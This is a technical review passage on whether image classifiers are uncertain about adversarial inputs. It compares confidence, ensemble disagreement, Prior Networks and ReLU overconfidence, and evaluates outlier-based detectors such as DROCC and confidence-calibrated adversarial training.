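A model can be confident about an input that lies off the data manifold, so showing that adversarial inputs lie off the manifold does not show that models are uncertain about them. Whether models are uncertain depends on which of three measures we use. A single network's reported confidence is often higher on adversarial images than on real ones. Disagreement among several networks and distance from the training data are better at identifying adversarial inputs. However, an attacker can craft inputs on which the networks agree, and distance from the training data mostly measures where an input lies rather than how uncertain the model is.

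### Three kinds of uncertainty

A classifier computes a score f_k for each class k, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_r)

The largest class probability is the classifier's *confidence*. Entropy, −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, summarises all the class probabilities p_k. It is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes share it equally.

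Low confidence can mean that an image is ambiguous or that the model knows little about images of that kind. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, separate the two by comparing several models that all fit the training data:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Suppose two networks classify a blurred photo of a pet, and each gives "cat" and "dog" 50%. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each individual prediction. The disagreement between the networks is the difference between the entropy of the average and the average individual entropy, which here is 0. If one network instead gives "cat" 100% and the other gives "dog" 100%, the average is still 50% each, but the individual entropies are 0 and the disagreement is 1 bit. This disagreement is called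 mutual information, and it measures *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data could remove. Ambiguity in the data itself is *aleatoric* uncertainty.

A Bayesian neural network treats its weights as random and keeps every setting that is plausible given the training data. Each setting is one of the competing models. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples these settings accurately but is too slow for large networks. Faster substitutes are dropout, which switches off random parts of one network on each run, and ensembles of networks trained separately from different starting weights.

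The third kind of uncertainty is distance from the training data, measured either in pixels or in a network's hidden layers. It requires a threshold but no second model. A single threshold may not suit every input, because a distance that is unusual where training images are dense may be ordinary where they are sparse.

The two-weight example, in which all the data lies on the line x₂ = 0 and training never changes w₂, shows how confidence, disagreement and distance from the data can differ. Take four networks with w₁ = 1 and w₂ equal to 10, −8, 2 and −4. An attack on the first network that moves the input (1, 0) twice the distance to the decision boundary takes it to about (0.98, −0.20). The first network's score changes from 1 to −1.02, so it is about as confident in the wrong label as it was in the right one. The other three networks give scores of 2.58, 0.58 and 1.78, all on the correct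 side. The attack can be detected from the disagreement between the networks or from the input's distance of 0.20 from the data, but not from the attacked network's own confidence.

### Why an ideal model would be uncertain off the data

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, give the most careful argument that a model should be uncertain off the data. They count an input as adversarial only if the model is confident about it, so a hesitant mistake doesn't qualify. They then impose two conditions on a Bayesian network with two classes:

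1. The network labels every training point correctly with complete certainty, along with every version of it produced by a transformation that keeps the label, such as shifting a digit sideways.
2. Its output is continuous, so around each of these points there is a ball in which it stays confident and correct. Outside all the balls, its disagreement must exceed a fixed level.

If "confident" means giving a class more than 90% probability, that level is 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90–10 split. Entropy is never smaller than disagreement, so outside the balls the network can't give either class more than 90%. Such a network has no adversarial examples, because it is right on every input inside a ball and isn't confident on any input outside them.

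Without the first condition, the result would be trivial, because a model that rejected everything except its training images would also be safe. Gal and Smith illustrate the condition with the two concentric spheres. A network built to ignore rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to learn the whole dataset, while a Bayesian network without that property would be uncertain about nearly all of both spheres.

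The result depends mostly on the second condition, which simply requires the model to be uncertain wherever it might otherwise be confidently wrong. Gal and Smith say they don't prove that such a network exists. The size of the balls depends on how quickly the network's output changes, not on how far the data extends, so even this ideal network need not become uncertain exactly at the support boundary.

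The conditions also don't specify whether faint noise counts as a label-preserving transformation, so they don't determine whether the ideal model should be confident about the noisy panda image.

#### A test with nearly ideal inference

To test whether a real network could come close to this ideal, Gal and Smith built a dataset with a known probability density. They trained a generator with a two-number latent code on MNIST and kept the digits 0, 1 and 4. They then defined a density over the codes and decoded 5,000 samples into images. Attacks on an ordinary network moved images into regions of lower density. On a grid of images covering the latent space, disagreement within an HMC network rose as density fell.

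They then attacked both networks and compared the results with random noise of the same maximum size per pixel:

| Network and size of change | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy under attack | Entropy under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary, 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| HMC, 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| HMC, 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |

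The HMC network behaved much as the theory predicts. The attack did little more damage than noise, and the network was uncertain about the adversarial images. But it was almost as uncertain about the noisy images, so its uncertainty reflected departures from the data in general and hardly distinguished adversarial perturbations from noise.

The ordinary network's entropy rose at the smaller attack size, then fell at the larger one. The smaller attack changed about half the labels, and many images were presumably near the decision boundary. Under the larger attack, nearly all the labels were wrong, and the network was more certain than it was about noise.

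### Uncertainty near the decision boundary

The same rise and fall appears in the work most often cited in favour of the uncertainty claim. The detector that Feinman and colleagues built, with dropout uncertainty as one of its two signals, reached an AUROC of 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They also counted how often an adversarial image was more uncertain than the image it came from, and than a copy with equally large random noise. These are their CIFAR-10 results:

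| Attack | More uncertain than original | More uncertain than noisy copy | Lower density than original |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.7% | 68.2% | 70.1% |
| Iterated FGSM, stopped at the first error | 83.4% | 83.3% | 76.4% |
| Iterated FGSM, continued well beyond it | 4.0% | 3.6% | 98.8% |
| JSMA, which changes a few pixels a lot | 93.5% | 87.4% | 91.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 92.9% | 88.2% | 92.4% |

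Four of the five attacks meet the standard for the uncertainty claim, since uncertainty is usually higher on their images than on both clean and noisy ones. The exception is the attack in the third row, which uses the same method as the second row's but continues after the label changes, so its perturbations have an average length of 2.14 instead of 0.48. Its images are further from their originals, and nearly all have lower density, but dropout uncertainty is almost always lower than before the attack.

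Dropout uncertainty seems to be high near the decision boundary, where switching off a few neurons can change the answer, and low on both sides. An attack that stops at the first error therefore stops where this uncertainty is greatest. The uncertainty did not rise with the longer perturbation, as it should have if it measured distance from the data.

Smith and Gal explain why stronger attacks reduce uncertainty. An attack moves probability from the correct class to other classes. Once nearly all the probability is on one wrong class, entropy is low. Disagreement can't exceed entropy, so it is low too. For example, if the average prediction gives one of two classes 99%, the disagreement is at most 0.08 bits. An attacker who makes the average prediction confidently wrong therefore keeps disagreement low without targeting it separately.

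On MNIST, Gal and Smith found that dropout also has "holes", regions far from the training data where its disagreement was close to zero but HMC's was not. They searched for these holes without gradients, and a dropout network gave more than 90% confidence to 76% of the meaningless images they produced, though they tried only 15. Combining several dropout networks filled some of the holes. On photographs of cats and dogs, disagreement within one dropout network detected a strong attack with an AUROC of 63%, and an ensemble of five raised this to 77%.

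In dropout results from 2025, uncertainty still rises or falls depending on how far the attack goes, but most of the small studies report a rise. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), a clean image had an uncertainty of 0.222, and adversarial copies had 0.278, 0.434 and 0.555 as the permitted change grew from 0.001 to 0.05. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports a sharp rise under attack for a classifier of face photographs. A rise over clean images helps detect attacks, but it would also occur if the attacked images were merely near a decision boundary.

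### When networks disagree off the data

The four networks in the two-weight example disagreed because training had not changed w₂. If the data had varied in both directions, training would have given all four similar weights, and they would have agreed even far from the data.

*Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry* (Penrod, Termotto et al., 2022) compared six uncertainty-aware methods on two interlocking crescents that fill part of a plane, on MNIST, and on clusters along a line in a plane. On the crescents, the members of an ensemble learned similar, simple boundaries, and their uncertainty identified distant outliers poorly. On the line, the members drew different boundaries through the surrounding empty space and disagreed in every direction off the line. Methods that measure distance from the data worked on both the crescents and the line.

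These results are the best geometric support for the uncertainty claim. When there are many directions in which the data doesn't vary, separately trained networks can differ along them, and their disagreement marks those directions. Penrod and colleagues therefore recommend using disagreement to detect off-manifold inputs and average entropy to find places where classes overlap.

However, they made the off-manifold "adversarial" points in the line dataset by adding random shifts, without searching for points that fool the ensemble. For the crescents and MNIST, they ran an attack but computed it on a substitute network. Their experiments therefore show that ensembles tend to disagree off the manifold, but not that they disagree at the points an attacker would choose. An attacker with access to every member can look for directions in which all of them make the same mistake, and such directions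 would exist if the networks had learned the same fragile features.

### Prior Networks

Instead of comparing several models, a Prior Network reports both kinds of uncertainty itself. For each class it outputs a positive number α_k, which we can think of as an amount of evidence. The probability of a class is its share of the total evidence, α₀. With α = (50, 50), the network has plenty of evidence that the image is ambiguous. With α = (1, 1), it has almost no evidence about anything. Both give 50% to each class, and only the total tells them apart. (The numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of probabilities.)

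Malinin and Gales trained such a network to give high totals on CIFAR-10 and a flat output, with α_k = 1 for every class, on outliers from CIFAR-100. They trained a second version with FGSM images as additional outliers. They scored each attack by how often it changed the label and escaped detection. They set the detection threshold so that this rate equalled the share of real images rejected.

Against iterated attacks, an ordinary network and a dropout network failed more than 90% of the time. The first Prior Network failed up to 80% of the time, and the version trained on FGSM examples at most 15%. For the other three networks, the AUROC for detecting attacks from uncertainty fell below 50%, which means they were usually less uncertain about attacked images than about real ones.

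Training on CIFAR-100 made the first Prior Network uncertain about new classes, but not about strong attacks. This fits Malinin and Gales's view that new classes lie on the manifold of natural images, while attacks move inputs off it. Training on FGSM attacks produced the missing uncertainty, but it came from that training rather than from any tendency of networks to be uncertain off the manifold.

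The second Prior Network also provides an early test of the use claim. Adding FGSM outliers left its AUROC against SVHN at 98.5%. The AUROC rose from 94.6% to 95.1% against LSUN, a collection of scenes, and from 94.6% to 94.9% against TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. These gains are no larger than the variation between training runs. Both versions used CIFAR-100 as outliers, so the experiment didn't test the effect of FGSM outliers alone.

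Attacks computed on a network with a different random seed almost never succeeded undetected, even against the ordinary network. Some of them must have failed to change the label, so this result doesn't measure uncertainty alone. Still, it suggests that the inputs on which a network is confidently wrong are partly specific to that network.

Malinin and Gales also tried an attack that keeps the reported uncertainty unchanged and swaps the outputs of the two most likely classes. It worked almost every time on the ordinary network, but on only 45% and 40% of images for the two Prior Networks. Malinin and Gales take this as support for the manifold hypothesis, although the attack may have failed on the other images because it was too weak.

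#### The same reversal in CLIP

The reversal seen in small classifiers from the 2010s also occurs in CLIP. CLIP is trained on image–text pairs and classifies an image by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) converted its similarity scores into Dirichlet evidence and attacked CIFAR-10 images with changes of at most 1/255 per pixel. CLIP was often less uncertain about the attacked images than about the clean ones, and they saw the same trend on other datasets.

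They then retrained CLIP's image encoder so that its evidence for an attacked image matched its evidence for the clean original. Average accuracy under a strong attack rose from 0.51% to 30.58% across 16 datasets, while clean accuracy fell from 64.45% to 54.17%. The retrained model's uncertainty also tracked the images' difficulty more closely.

### Why confidence does not fall with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that these networks can be highly confident on inputs far from the training data, where one might expect them to be uncertain.

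A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. A straight line from the origin in almost any direction eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, every class score changes at a constant rate along the line. Unless two classes have exactly the same rate, the gap between the highest score and the next grows without limit, and the confidence approaches 100%. With two classes and a gap equal to the distance travelled, the confidence is 73% at distance 1, 99.3% at 5 and 99.995% at 10.

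The theorem doesn't explain adversarial examples directly, because it concerns points arbitrarily far from the data, and adversarial examples are close to it. Pixel values are also limited, so no image can be arbitrarily far away. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the effect on images by brightening random noise until the network was 99.9% confident about it, then clipping every pixel to its allowed range. On each of four datasets, the network was still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the clipped images.

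They also measured confidence on several kinds of input to a network trained on CIFAR-10:

| Input | Mean confidence | AUROC against clean CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 85.6% |
| SVHN | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 82.7% |
| PGD on CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 3.4% |

Confidence separated new classes and noise from the training data moderately well. It failed on adversarial images, which had higher confidence than clean images in nearly 97% of pairings. The attack took 80 steps and could change each pixel by up to a tenth of its range, so it could move images well past the decision boundary. This makes it comparable to Feinman and colleagues' continued attack, but a poor guide to images that have only just crossed the boundary.

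Other designs don't have this problem. A radial basis function network computes each class score by adding up contributions from the training points, and each contribution shrinks rapidly with distance:

f_k(x) = Σ a_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Far from every training point, all the scores are close to zero and every class gets almost the same probability. Hein and colleagues calculated that with ten classes, γ = 1 and coefficients that differ by at most 100 in total between any two classes, no class can get more than 11% once the nearest training point is 2.64 away. The formula itself makes the model uncertain far from the data. Hein and colleagues concluded that ReLU networks can't have this property everywhere unless their design changes, although training can lower their confidence in the regions it covers.

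### How much of image space gets a confident label

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli asked which images a classifier is confident about. They started from random noise, changed it step by step to raise the probability the classifier gave a chosen class, and stopped when that probability passed 90%. They repeated this many times and measured how many dimensions the resulting images spanned.

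Their measure is the *participation ratio*. Find the perpendicular directions along which the samples vary independently, let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances in those directions, and compute

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Four equal variances give 4. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, the confident images had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Real photographs of one class had a ratio of about 10. (This doesn't conflict with the 216 directions that hold 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, since weak directions add little to the ratio.)

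The network's confident images varied about equally in almost all directions that lead off the data, whereas they should vary little in those directions if the network were uncertain there. CLIP showed the same pattern. Photographs typically have a similarity of about 0.3 to a simple description, and white noise about 0.25, but the search easily produced images above 0.6. These images looked like noise and spanned more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. Replacing the description with a string of random letters gave the same result.

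But a high participation ratio doesn't prove that the confident region fills the space. Points on a thin hollow sphere vary equally in every direction, so they have the highest possible ratio, yet the shell contains almost no volume. The samples also began as random noise, which varies equally in every direction. If noise needs only a small change to pass 90% confidence, the results will keep most of that variation. The ratio then mainly reflects how close noise is to a confident label, which is informative but isn't the dimension of the whole region.

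#### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues model the confident region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 arises because two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when we square the difference. In each of the D − d directions that the ellipsoid lacks, nothing can reduce that gap. In the other d directions, the ellipsoid's own size makes up some or all of it.

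In their simulation with 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. For comparison, the squared distance between two random points is 512. The model explains why the region gets closer as it gains dimensions, but not why adversarial examples are as close as they are. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while changing every pixel by 8/255, the usual limit on CIFAR-10, moves an image a distance of only 1.7.

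Salvatore and colleagues tested the prediction on 18 CIFAR-10 networks that ranged from undefended to highly robust. More robust networks had confident regions with lower participation ratios, and those regions were further from random noise. The most robust still had a ratio of about 250. In a few of their classes with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140, the search produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer instead of noise.

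These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, partly because the method itself links the two quantities. A longer search from noise increases the measured distance and also gives the samples more opportunity to lose the noise's variation. The 90% cutoff is also stricter for robust networks. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about real images, while robust ones are typically 60% to 70% confident even when they are right. The search therefore requires a robust network to be more confident than it is about most photographs.

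### Reported and ideal uncertainty

The phrase "directions where the model is uncertain" fits an ordinary network only near its decision boundary. An attack that stops there produces images the network is uncertain about, and one that continues produces images it classifies with more confidence than real photographs. Since the attacker decides when to stop, the network's uncertainty at an adversarial input depends on the attack's settings as much as on the data. The phrase fits an ensemble or an HMC network better, provided that the attack didn't target it as a whole, but such a model is also uncertain about many other departures from the data.

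The claim that models are uncertain at adversarial inputs is more defensible as a statement about what they *ought* to report, though researchers disagree about what that is. Malinin and Gales trained their network to report no evidence for any class at an FGSM image, which suits a detector that should reject anything altered. Lu, Tao and colleagues trained theirs to report the same evidence as for the clean original, which suits a classifier that should recognise a panda despite faint noise.

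Adversarial inputs can be useful as training outliers even if models are not uncertain about them. A detector that relies on confidence already rejects adversarial inputs that get low confidence, so it has little to learn from them. It wrongly accepts those that are confidently misclassified, so training on them as outliers can at least move its boundary.

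## Training detectors to reject points just outside the data

The most direct way to turn adversarial inputs into outliers is to search outward from a training point and label whatever the search finds as outside the data. Researchers have done this since 2017. How well it works depends on how far they search. One objection is that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat.

### An extra class for adversarial inputs

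In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) gave a classifier an extra output class for adversarial inputs. They trained an ordinary classifier and attacked it, then trained a new one on a mixture of two-thirds clean inputs and one-third adversarial inputs, with the adversarial inputs assigned to the extra class. Then they attacked the new classifier.

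On MNIST this worked very well against the attack used in training. After training on FGSM digits with ε = 0.275, the classifier put 99.78% of FGSM digits with ε = 0.2 and 99.99% of those with ε = 0.4 into the extra class. Its accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. But it detected only 9.63% of digits from JSMA, the attack that changes a few pixels a lot, and mislabelled the rest. By contrast, a classifier trained on JSMA digits detected 96.6% of FGSM digits with ε = 0.275.

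If the classifier had learned to assign points outside the data to the extra class, the choice of attack should have mattered much less. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, including the blank background, and the classifier probably learned to spot that. Grosse and colleagues note that later work broke their detector with optimisation-based attacks.

*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) added adversarial samples as outliers when training anomaly detectors for medical data. Recall, the share of attacks caught, rose by an average of 16.2% against attackers without access to the model and 3.93% against attackers with it. The method also restricted training to patients with more regular data, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the outliers. The anomalies were themselves attacks, so the study tested how well the detectors catch attacks, not how well they find where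 the data ends.

### DROCC

*DROCC* (Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) aims to detect anomalies of any kind when all the training data comes from one "normal" class. A network trained only on normal data can get a perfect score by accepting everything, so training also requires outliers. DROCC generates them by attacking the detector.

Attacking a detector can find mistakes that attacking a classifier misses. In the segment example, no attack on the cat–dog classifier went near the tip at (1, 0), because the other class lay in a different direction. But if a detector wrongly accepts (1.2, 0), a search for accepted points that starts at the tip can find it, and training can then correct the mistake.

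Goyal and colleagues assume that normal data lies on a low-dimensional manifold that is nearly flat at small scales, and that the training set covers it well. Most points more than a small distance r from a training point should then be anomalous. Training goes as follows:

1. Train the detector f for a while on normal points alone, with the label +1.
2. For each normal point x, draw a random shift h.
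3. Move h in small steps towards points that the detector takes for normal, which are the points where the loss for the label −1 is highest.
4. After each step, rescale h if necessary so that its length stays between r and γr. This keeps the search inside a shell around x.
5. Label x + h as −1, and update the detector on both x and x + h.

The detector's weights θ minimise

λ‖θ‖² + Σ [ loss(f(x), +1) + μ · max loss(f(x + h), −1) ]

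where the sum runs over the training points and the maximum over all h in the shell. The first term keeps the weights small, and μ, which is 0.5 or 1, sets how much the outliers count. Goyal and colleagues usually set γ to 2. For images they set it to 1, which shrinks the shell to a sphere of radius r.

In the full definition, an outlier must be at least r from *every* training point. Checking all those distances takes a lot of computation, so the algorithm checks only the distance to the point where the search began. On the segment with r = 0.2, a search from (0, 0) could therefore end at (0.2, 0), and the algorithm would label real data as an anomaly. The search even favors such points, because it looks for points the detector accepts. Goyal and colleagues report that this doesn't happen in practice, and they can give the outliers less weight as a precaution. High codimension helps, because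 a random shift almost never points along the manifold. The search also moves very little. For CIFAR-10, they list step lengths of 0.001 or 0.01 and radii from 8 to 40.

#### Results on images and tables

For CIFAR-10, they treated each class in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. These are the AUROCs averaged over the ten classes:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training image | 59.5% |
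| Deep SVDD, which maps normal images close to a single point | 64.8% |
| DROCC with random shifts of the same size | 69.3% |
| DROCC with the search | 74.2% |

The last two rows are among the better evidence for the use claim. The anomalies are photographs of unseen classes, and the two versions differ only in how they choose outliers at a given distance. Searching for outliers added about 5 points over shifting points randomly, but over a third of that gain comes from one class, deer, and random shifts did very slightly better on cats, frogs and ships. The listed steps are also so short that it isn't obvious why the search helps this much.

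An older method, which trains a network to recognise how an image has been flipped or rotated, did better still, averaging 86.0%. It relies on photographs usually having a right way up. When Goyal and colleagues added flipped and slightly rotated images to the normal data, the older method's average fell to 69.1%, while DROCC's was 71.6%.

On medical and biological tables, DROCC had higher F1 scores than the best rival methods. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. DROCC scored 0.78 against 0.73 on thyroid disease, 0.69 against 0.54 on heart arrhythmia, and 0.68 against 0.62 on abalone, a shellfish. This kind of data may suit the method better than photographs do. A sick patient's record can be anomalous because a few measurements don't fit the rest, and a step off the manifold produces roughly the same kind of mismatch.

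### The radius sets the boundary

Suppose the training points lie every 0.1 along the segment from −1 to 1, and every outlier is at least r from all of them. If a detector places its boundary midway between the training points and the nearest outliers, the boundary will be about r/2 from the data.

| Radius r | Boundary above the segment | Boundary past the tip | Input (0, 0.15) | Input (1.3, 0) |
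|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | rejected | rejected |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 | accepted | accepted |

Both rows use the same data, and both detectors separate it perfectly from their own outliers, so the training loss gives no reason to choose the smaller radius. If anything, it favours the larger one, because a wide gap is easier to fit. The data does rule out very small radii. With r = 0.03, the point (0.05, 0) would count as an outlier even though it lies on the segment, because the nearest training points are 0.05 away. The spacing of the training data therefore sets a minimum for r but no maximum, and nothing else in the data sets one. Above that minimum, whoever picks r decides where the detector puts the edge of the data.

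Goyal and colleagues call the choice of radius "very critical". Too small a value makes training difficult, and too large a value leaves a loose boundary that lets anomalies through. They suggest a value near half the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 28 for CIFAR-10, but they used 8 for aeroplanes and cars, 16 for trucks and 40 for birds. Photographs of birds probably do not extend five times as far from their training examples as photographs of cars do. Choosing between 8 and 40 by comparing AUROCs also requires labelled anomalies, so the estimate of where the data ends then depends partly on those anomalies.

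They also tested DROCC on data with a known edge, a solid ball of radius 1. It detected anomalies at a distance of 1.2 from the centre with an AUROC of 99.44%, and reached 100% only at 1.6, because its boundary lay slightly too far out. Distance to the nearest training point scored 100% throughout, without using any outliers. On points just above and below a sine wave, DROCC scored 96.80% and nearest-neighbour distance 100%. So plain distance already finds the edge when data is dense and has few dimensions. DROCC does better than plain distance on photographs, but nobody can check where the edge of that data is.

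#### What later users did about it

In *Universal Anomaly Detection at the LHC*, Caron, García Navarro and colleagues (2024) applied DROCC to simulated particle collisions. DROCC's AUROC fluctuated strongly during training, so stopping at an arbitrary moment could give a poor detector. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) also warns that the optimisation may be unstable. Caron and colleagues used simulated examples of new physics to decide when to stop and how to set the parameters. These differed from the examples in the final test, but the method no longer relied on normal data alone.

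Their own alternative sets the size of the change by how hard it is to detect instead of by distance. They shifted the energies and angles of particles, added or removed some, and adjusted the amount of distortion until a network could tell distorted collisions from real ones with an AUROC of about 0.85. In a search for events with four top quarks, this method reached an AUROC of 0.754, against 0.71 for DROCC. The target of 0.85 came from earlier searches for known signals, so it also relies on information from outside the data, though it may be easier to choose sensibly.

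Other methods use a second network to choose the perturbation for each sample. In PLAD, that network multiplies and shifts the pixel values, and a penalty keeps the changes small. *Removing Geometric Bias in One-Class Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Feature Perturbation* (Hermary, Gaudillière and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the features of a pretrained network. It lists mean CIFAR-10 AUROCs of 69.9% for DROCC (lower than Goyal and colleagues' own figures), 75.1% for PLAD and 84.5% for the new method. The penalty's weight replaces the radius as the setting that controls how far the outliers are from the data, with a heavier penalty bringing them closer. Results depended little on this weight. The mean AUROC was 83.4% with one fixed weight and 84.5% with the best weight for each class, which is an improvement on radii that vary fivefold. But Hermary and colleagues concede that without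 prior knowledge of both normal and abnormal data, nothing guarantees that a perturbed normal sample is a real anomaly.

Work from 2026 tailors the placement of artificial outliers to the anomalies one expects. *TPA-AD* (2026), which studies faults in machine bearings, aims for artificial anomalies just outside the normal manifold, in roughly the directions that real faults take. In one of its datasets, the real faults lay along or beyond the outer edge of the normal region. *Towards One-for-All Anomaly Detection for Tabular Data* (2026) combines several ways of generating anomalies, on the grounds that a single one covers too little and can bias the boundary.

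### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, who also ran the FONTS experiments, replaced the sharp line between inside and outside with a gradual one. Half of each training batch is clean. For the other half, PGD looks for a change of at most ε per pixel that makes the network as confident as possible in a wrong class. The network then learns to give an image altered by δ the probabilities

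λ · (true label) + (1 − λ) · (equal probability for every class)

with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)^ρ and ρ = 10. Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel. With ten classes, the target for the true class falls quickly:

| Largest change, as a share of ε | Target for the true class |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 10.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

On CIFAR-10, ε is 0.03, so the second row is a change of 0.003, which is less than one brightness level in an 8-bit file. Saving the image could erase a change that small, yet the target has already dropped below half. The slope is a design choice, as is DROCC's radius.

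At test time the network rejects any image whose top probability is below a threshold, set to accept 99% of the clean images it classifies correctly.

#### Beyond the training size

Training includes no images altered by more than ε. Stutz and colleagues still expect the network to have low confidence on such images, because the training target has already levelled off at equal probabilities for all classes and nothing pushes the predictions elsewhere. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to be highly confident in the true class all the way to ε. That confidence can't extend indefinitely, because images of other classes lie further out.

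They tested this with several kinds of attack that neither network had trained on. Each cell gives the error rate among accepted images, first for ordinary adversarial training and then for the calibrated version:

| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type and size as in training | 1.7% / 7.4% | 56.0% / 39.1% | 62.7% / 68.4% |
| Same type, larger | 100% / 11.9% | 88.4% / 53.1% | 93.7% / 92.4% |
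| L2 (Euclidean length) | 81.5% / 0.3% | 99.4% / 29.0% | 98.4% / 52.2% |
| L1 (total change) | 24.6% / 1.8% | 99.5% / 31.7% | 98.4% / 58.8% |
| L0 (number of pixels) | 23.9% / 14.8% | 73.6% / 3.5% | 74.4% / 23.0% |
| Any change to the border | 73.7% / 0.2% | 33.6% / 3.7% | 78.7% / 66.1% |

The calibrated network does much better than an ordinary adversarially trained network on most unseen types of attack, and it loses less accuracy on clean images. Its error on clean CIFAR-10 images was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for ordinary adversarial training and 8.3% for a network with no defence.

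The second row directly tests extrapolation, and the network fails on CIFAR-10. When the permitted change doubled from 0.03 to 0.06, the error rate rose from 68.4% to 92.4%. The larger limit also permits every change allowed under the smaller one, so the extra errors come from images between the two limits, where the network became confident again. If the network had learned where the data ends, moving further out should not have helped the attacker.

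Some of the successes may shrink under stronger attacks. On SVHN, the best single attack produced an error rate of 23.6%, but taking the worst case over 84 attempts raised it to 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, a single attempt came close to the worst case. The error rate also leaves out altered images that the network rejects but could have classified correctly, so rejecting too many of them doesn't raise it.

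Stutz and colleagues also started from random noise and searched nearby for images the network was confident about. The calibrated network accepted none of them on any of the three datasets, while undefended networks accepted between 83% and 100%. This is good evidence that training close to the data can lower confidence far from it, at least for noise. Their main results don't include photographs of unseen classes, which are outside the data in the other sense, past its edge.

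### Whether a perturbed cat is still a cat

Faint noise added to a photograph of a cat can make a classifier label it "dog". Ordinary adversarial training teaches the classifier to label the noisy image "cat". Grosse and colleagues train it to put the image in the extra class, and Stutz and colleagues train it to give every class equal probability if the noise reaches ε. One network can't satisfy more than one of these rules at the same point.

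The argument for labeling an adversarial picture of a cat "cat" is that it still shows a cat. Grosse and colleagues themselves argue that an adversarial example still belongs to its original class, so it is consistent with the real distribution of that class and differs only from the distribution that the classifier learned. If so, the extra class contains inputs that are inside the real data, and a detector trained on them learns a boundary that is too tight. Rejecting adversarial examples also lets anyone who can add faint noise to an image make the system refuse it.

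One argument for rejection is that the label "cat" can't stay correct however far an image is altered. Stutz and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of two points, a cat at 0 and a dog at ε, where altering the cat by ε gives the dog. Adversarial training then requires both labels at the same point, and the best it can do is misclassify the rarer animal, so if 30% of the data is cats, the error is 30%. Their method instead trains for equal probabilities on the altered copies, which leaves the clean examples to decide the label at each point and brings the error to zero. A second argument is that a model can reject a strange input without knowing its class, which may be why rejection carried over better to unseen attacks.

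#### When both rules can hold

The simplest way to reconcile the two rules is to apply them at different distances. A system can keep the label within ε of a training image and reject everything beyond a larger radius r. DROCC's larger radii fit this scheme. On inputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a shift of length 40 changes each CIFAR-10 pixel value by about 0.72 standard deviations, which is heavy, visible noise. At a radius of 8, the change is only about 0.14 standard deviations, and the two rules could conflict.

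*RODEO* (2025) keeps the original labels on perturbed training images and gives the extra label to separately generated outliers, which it also perturbs. Training images and outliers can each move by up to ε, so the labels are consistent as long as no training image lies within 2ε of an outlier. Whether a point has been perturbed then doesn't indicate whether it is outside the data, and the boundary depends on where the generated outliers are.

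*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) instead splits the label between the original class and an added "dummy" class for perturbed images that are hard to classify. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) targets this type of defence.

*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) keeps every label but changes the attack. It penalises perturbations that move an image's internal features away from its class, so that training concentrates on points where the original label is still believable. This is the opposite of DROCC, which learns from off-manifold points rather than treating them as a distraction from the real data.

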